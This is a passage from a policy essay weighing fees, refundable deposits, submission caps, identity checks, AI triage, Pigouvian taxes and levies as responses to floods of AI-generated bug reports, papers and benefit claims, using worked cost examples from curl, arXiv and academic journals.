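Counting broadly makes more rules look worthwhile, but it also makes more of them look burdensome. If 400 million Europeans each spend three seconds dismissing a cookie notice a hundred times a year, the notices take up 33 million hours of their time annually. An analyst who counts only companies' compliance costs would miss those hours, just as one who counts only large losses misses the junk reports. The agency with the one-minute rule would also have to show that the rule saves the minute without taking up another elsewhere, and that no cheaper option does the same. For the invented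 rule, the last condition is the hardest to meet, because a platform that already knew who its users were could probably enforce posted limits for less than $6 million.

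## Fees, limits, taxes and funds as remedies

The invented rule for automated reports would make senders and platforms pay to reduce work that volunteers now do for free. A legislator could instead charge the chatbot companies, or leave the work where it is. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making this kind of choice by putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party, whether or not at fault, will then prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the damage.

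A maintainer spends 45 minutes, worth $30, finding out that a bug report is false. The sender might find out in ten minutes, worth $5 at $30 an hour, by testing the supposed flaw first. Many senders lack the skill, but an AI agent that can run code could do the test for them, so the AI provider may be able to prevent some false reports even more cheaply. But the provider doesn't know which of its answers people will send on. The platform that carries the reports cannot easily judge whether one is true, but it can see that the same account has sent nine others.

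The answer changes when the submissions are honest. Someone who needs a chatbot to understand a benefit form can do little to reduce the office's work, but the office can simplify the form.

### What governments have tried

Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses to a flooded public service into two strategies, suppressing demand and increasing capacity, with two approaches under each.

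| Approach | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make applying harder | Fees, caps, appointments in person | Quick to introduce | Shuts out poorer and less digitally skilled people |
| Make claims worth less | Lower payments, fines for failed claims | Works however good AI tools become | Needs legislation and can conflict with aims such as reducing poverty |
| Redesign the service | Structured forms, payments without an application | Can improve the service for everyone | Can take years and a large initial investment |
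| Use AI to process requests | Sorting, routine letters, simple decisions | Can grow with demand | The law often limits automated decisions |

Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 cases in the flooding dataset, mostly on a small scale. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made access harder in 14 and changed the design of the service in 13. Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on the sender's internet address. The Netherlands stopped middlemen from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

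Making access harder has limits even as an emergency measure. A cap on the number of complaints does not limit their length, and many countries prohibit fees for welfare applications. Schmitz and colleagues still expect governments to restrict access, because it is the only response they can introduce quickly once a surge has begun. They therefore recommend that governments identify now which services are vulnerable to a surge, add digital identity checks to those services and determine which responses are legal.

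### Fees and refundable deposits

Academic journals have long charged submission fees. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals and found that 113 charge one, with a median of $143. Of the top 50 journals, 34 charge a fee, compared with one of the bottom 50. Waiting also deters submissions, since an author who expects a year's delay may not submit even when submission is free. A slow journal can therefore limit its queue with a smaller fee than a fast journal would need.

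A fee at one journal may only shift submissions to other journals. If half of authors try again after each rejection, up to a limit of five journals, each manuscript generates 1.94 submissions on average. If they all keep trying, it generates five. A fee saves reviewers' time overall only if some authors stop sooner or choose journals that use fewer reviewers, and nobody has measured how many do. Similarly, someone deterred by one software project's fee could send the same report to another project.

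A refundable deposit is more selective. Bram Cohen argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that people now send long-shot reports because trying costs them almost nothing, and that even a $100 deposit would probably make a huge difference. Readers of Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* suggested something similar for new reporters, though one doubted that it would help.

Suppose a project keeps a deposit $D$ if a report is junk and returns it otherwise. A self-interested sender with a chance $p$ of earning a reward $B$, who spends $c$ on preparing the report, submits when

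$$pB - (1-p)D > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c + D}{B + D}.$$

With the earlier $500 reward and 50 cents of preparation, a $30 deposit, equal to the cost of checking, raises the minimum chance of being valid that makes a report worth sending from 0.1% to 5.8%. A $100 deposit raises it to 16.8%. Fewer than 5% of the reports to curl in 2025 were valid, so a sender with an average chance would not have risked $30. In spring 2026, when 15 to 16% were valid, the same sender would have risked $30 but not $100, so the larger deposit would have turned away a typical sender just when the reports had become useful.

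Deposits suit most volunteer projects badly because those projects pay no reward. If someone reports a flaw out of goodwill and values helping at $20, a $30 deposit makes the report worth sending only when they are at least 61% sure of it.

The formula also assumes that the sender has the money. A student who is 90% sure of a real flaw would expect to gain about $446. But the student may not have a spare $30, or a bank card the project accepts, and the project may hold the money for weeks before anyone reads the report. A company that sends a thousand speculative reports can more easily find $30,000. Fourie makes the same point about journals, where a later refund does not help an author who cannot pay the fee upfront.

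The project could reduce this unfairness by billing senders after rejecting a report, or by accepting everyone's first report free. In the earlier example, 33,600 people sent ten junk reports each. If only the first were free, the project would accept at most 33,600 of them free, and checking those would cost about $1 million instead of $10.1 million. Both changes require the project to know who the senders are.

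Deposits also rely on people judging their own chances well. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) notes that authors surveyed at a large computer science conference gave their paper a median 70% chance of acceptance, while the conference accepted about 25%. Someone convinced by a chatbot that they have found a flaw may pay the deposit and lose it. The volunteer then gets $30 but still has to read the report. A project that keeps the deposits earns money by rejecting reports, so the forfeited money should probably go to somebody else.

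### Caps and identity checks

A cap requires less of senders, who only need to know which of their submissions are best. Lawford cites evidence that people are good at this. At one machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

In Lawford's model, an author has $M$ papers of varying value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit only $K$ of them. The average value of the submitted papers is then

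$$1 - \frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}.$$

If paper quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, an author who submits everything averages 0.5. An author who may submit only two papers, and picks the best, averages 0.75 when choosing from five and about 0.86 when choosing from ten. So if AI doubles the number of papers an author can write, the average submission under a cap improves, even when the additional papers are no better than the old ones.

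A fee can produce the same number of submissions as a cap but distribute them very differently. Suppose each author has eight papers, a fee cuts submissions to an average of two per author, and money matters twice as much to half the authors as to the others. In Lawford's model, the more sensitive half submits nothing and the other half submits four papers each. However, a fee lets an author with an unusually strong set of papers submit more of them, and it does slightly better than a cap when all authors are equally sensitive to it.

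The largest recent test of a cap is at arXiv, the preprint server. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose another 4% in October, to a record 42,152. Growth had averaged about 3% a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign yet that the cap slowed it, though one month is a short test.

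There are several possible reasons. The cap doesn't limit the number of people who submit, and two papers a month is more than most researchers write. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. Some journals count every author instead. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year. This prevents coauthors from getting around the limit by taking turns, but it may discourage people from working together.

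A person can also get around a cap by opening more accounts. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore treats caps and identity checks as inseparable, since identity checks alone do not limit volume. Schmitz and colleagues report that over 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity system. A benefits office can also use such a system to fill in what the state already knows about an applicant, saving work for both. Volunteers who check software have no comparable system, and a serious researcher may have good reasons to report a flaw anonymously.

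A penalty can take away access instead of money. According to AlternativeTo, arXiv bans authors for a year if they submit low-quality AI-generated papers, such as ones with invented references. A ban is no easier on a rich sender than on a poor one, but it works only if the sender can't come back under another name.

Other institutions have turned away whole categories of work. SocArXiv, a server for social science papers, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to distribute such papers elsewhere. The Decoder reports that arXiv now requires peer review before it accepts computer science review articles and position papers. Both policies protect moderators by shifting some of the checking to others.

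### Proof from the sender, screening by AI

GitHub, the code-hosting company, asks people who want a reward for finding flaws in its own products to provide a working demonstration, according to its *Raising the bar*. That follows Calabresi's principle, because the sender does the test that would otherwise fall to the recipient. Asking for a demonstration is probably the best single measure against false reports, but it will miss real flaws that the finder cannot exploit, and it does nothing about valid reports of trivial flaws.

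Recipients increasingly have AI read reports first. HackenProof, a platform for bug reports, handles 70% of submissions without a human reader and aims to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). The danger is that the AI will reject genuine reports. Suppose it stops 80% of junk reports but also 10% of genuine ones. Across the 2,000 projects in the running example, it would save about $19 million a year in checking and delay, if a day's delay costs 60 cents. It would also discard 60,000 genuine reports, a loss of $30 million if each is worth $500 to the projects' users, as assumed earlier. Moving doubtful reports to the back of the queue instead of rejecting them would avoid most of this loss, provided that somebody eventually reads them.

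Senders also adapt to a screen. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) models authors who learn which feature of a manuscript the screen looks for and repair it without improving the paper. People can likewise ask a chatbot for a report that will pass. A demonstration that the recipient can run is harder to fake than a well-organised text. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, the chief executive of HackerOne, the platform that curl uses, has warned against rejecting AI-generated reports outright, because many recent ones are better.

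### What platforms and AI providers can do

A platform can limit each sender's reports across all the projects. If it allowed each account only two unresolved reports and suspended the account once maintainers had rejected both, each of the 33,600 senders could submit two junk reports instead of ten. That would cut the total by 80%, as long as suspended senders couldn't open new accounts. The platform pays for this once for all 2,000 projects, and the limit burdens people who have several honest reports to send at the same time. Limits on automated accounts work in the same way, and a platform can exempt accounts whose earlier reports were valid.

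Platforms can also give maintainers better tools. GitHub already lets them temporarily restrict comments and contributions to people who have contributed before. This shuts out newcomers, who were a growing source of useful work for curl in 2026.

The main legal duty of AI providers in the European Union, under Article 50 of the AI Act, is to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty has applied since August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. Marks help people who need to know whether a person wrote something, such as the moderators of AskHistorians. But text can lose its mark when somebody rewords it, and a model running on the sender's own computer may not add one, so an unmarked post may still come from a machine.

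Labelling AI use does not help maintainers tell which bug reports are valid. Almost all the reports to curl in spring 2026 showed signs of AI use, so a maintainer who filtered out labelled reports would have lost nearly all the valid ones too. Zhang and Zhang suggest labelling verified human work instead, so that readers who want it can find it without searching through generated content.

Another proposal is to identify AI agents by having them sign their requests with a cryptographic key linked to their operator. A recipient could then limit each operator's requests or complain to the operator. This might help a great deal once agents file claims by themselves, but it would have done little about the surges so far, in which people mostly submitted chatbot-written text by hand.

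Identification is already useful against crawlers. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site owner sets a price for each request, and a crawler that doesn't pay gets no page. A charge suits this harm because a computer can count the requests, and each one uses a similar amount of capacity. The system fails if a crawler poses as a human visitor.

### A tax equal to the harm

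Economists have a standard answer to externalities, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. The state taxes each unit of the activity by the harm that one more unit does to others:

$$\text{tax per unit} = \text{marginal external harm}.$$

People then continue only when the activity is worth more to them than the total harm it causes. For junk bug reports, the marginal harm is the $30 of checking plus the delay that one more report causes. The table again prices a day's delay at 60 cents and uses the earlier queue, in which a project can check 40 reports a month and receives 25 genuine ones.

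| Junk reports already arriving each month | Extra waiting caused by one more, over all genuine reports | Correct tax on one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 days | $32 |
| 10 | 30 days | $48 |
| 14 | 750 days | $480 |

The charge for the same report should be fifteen times as high at an overloaded project as at a quiet one, and no tax office could keep track of that. Zhang and Zhang derive a tax for their market of generated content, $\beta\eta/(1+\eta D)$, which instead falls as the amount of AI content $D$ grows, because readers in their model mind each additional item less. With $\beta$ and $\eta$ equal to one, it falls from 1 when there is no AI content to 0.09 at ten units. They conclude that a flat licence fee would be inefficient, since a company that has paid it has no reason to produce less. An official would have to know which model fits before deciding whether the tax should rise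 or fall with volume.

Worthless and valuable reports also look alike when they are submitted. A $30 tax on every report would fall on genuine ones too, and the state could exempt those only after someone had checked the reports. A forfeited deposit is in effect a tax on junk alone, because the recipient decides whether to keep the money after reading the report. If chatbots give a trillion answers a year, a tax on their output to cover the $10.1 million harm would come to a thousandth of a cent per answer, too little to discourage anyone.

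Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the exact external cost is often unknowable, but argue that a tax can also redistribute AI's costs and gains and pay for oversight. They count the work of verifying generated content among AI's externalities, but the taxes they develop in detail address lost payroll taxes and data centres' use of electricity and water. Electricity and water use are easier to tax because utilities already meter them. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

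Faivre and Cen consider a tax on the use of AI models through a provider's interface, charged by volume or by price. Such a tax would not cover the training of new models and could encourage large companies to build their own. Providers might also pass it on to customers or move abroad. Higher prices would help if they reduced harmful use, but someone who pastes one false bug report would hardly notice them. Faivre and Cen also argue that a tax is practical because governments already know how to collect taxes and the US Senate can pass tax measures by a simple majority.

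### A levy that pays for the checking

A tax too small to deter anyone can still raise enough money to help. A 0.01% levy on AI companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year, about the cost of checking all the junk reports in the example. Unlike the abatement fund in the New Mexico case against Meta, a levy doesn't require a court to find that a company caused harm. Several European countries similarly charge a levy on devices and storage media and pay the money to authors and performers, because nobody can trace each private copy.

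The money would help most where queues are longest. If each of the 2,000 projects bought 7.5 more hours of checking a month, it could handle 50 reports instead of 40. The average wait for a genuine report would fall from 30 days to less than three, even if just as much junk arrived. At $40 an hour, the extra hours would cost $7.2 million a year.

That calculation assumes that qualified people are willing to sell those hours. Fourie has the same reservation about paying academic reviewers, since a fee buys more reviewing only if reviewers respond to the money. Some volunteers would welcome a part-time wage, while others choose to maintain software in the evening because it is not their job. Germany's federal government has paid for work on widely used free software since 2022, so such payments are at least administratively feasible.

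Dividing up the money from a levy is harder than collecting it. Paying projects for each junk bug report would give them a reason to call more reports junk. Paying by popularity would miss the small projects that are most likely to shut down unnoticed. A fund could instead pay for shared staff who check reports for many projects, which would also even out the work between quiet and busy projects. The levy still falls on every AI customer, including the great majority who have never sent a bug report, and it gives people who send junk reports no reason to stop.

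### Should institutions simply adapt?

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap of two papers a month because it restores an old limit on how fast people could write and ties the pace of science to the hours volunteer moderators have. Researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and rejected papers count towards the cap. Avasthi argues that institutions should change how they check papers instead of restricting submissions.

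This objection is strongest when the submissions are good. If chatbots help people claim benefits they were always entitled to, the agency should hire staff, redesign its forms and ask for a larger budget. A fee or a cap would only restore the old barrier. The objection is also persuasive where software can do most of the checking. In the model by Bichler and Gopal, where AI checks take no time, adapting would mean having people handle only the questions that software cannot settle.

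The case against a cap is weaker when the surge comes faster than the institution can change, as it did at some German social courts. A temporary cap can then be reasonable, though it is easy to leave in place if it works tolerably well. A legislature could set an end date, after which the office would have to show that it still cannot cope in order to keep the cap.

Adaptation also costs money, which a volunteer project usually doesn't have. curl has adapted by closing for a month and by making people report minor flaws in public, and its users bear some of the risk. Whoever can adapt most cheaply doesn't have to be the one who pays. A project could redesign its reporting form and buy screening software, and a levy on AI companies could pay for both.
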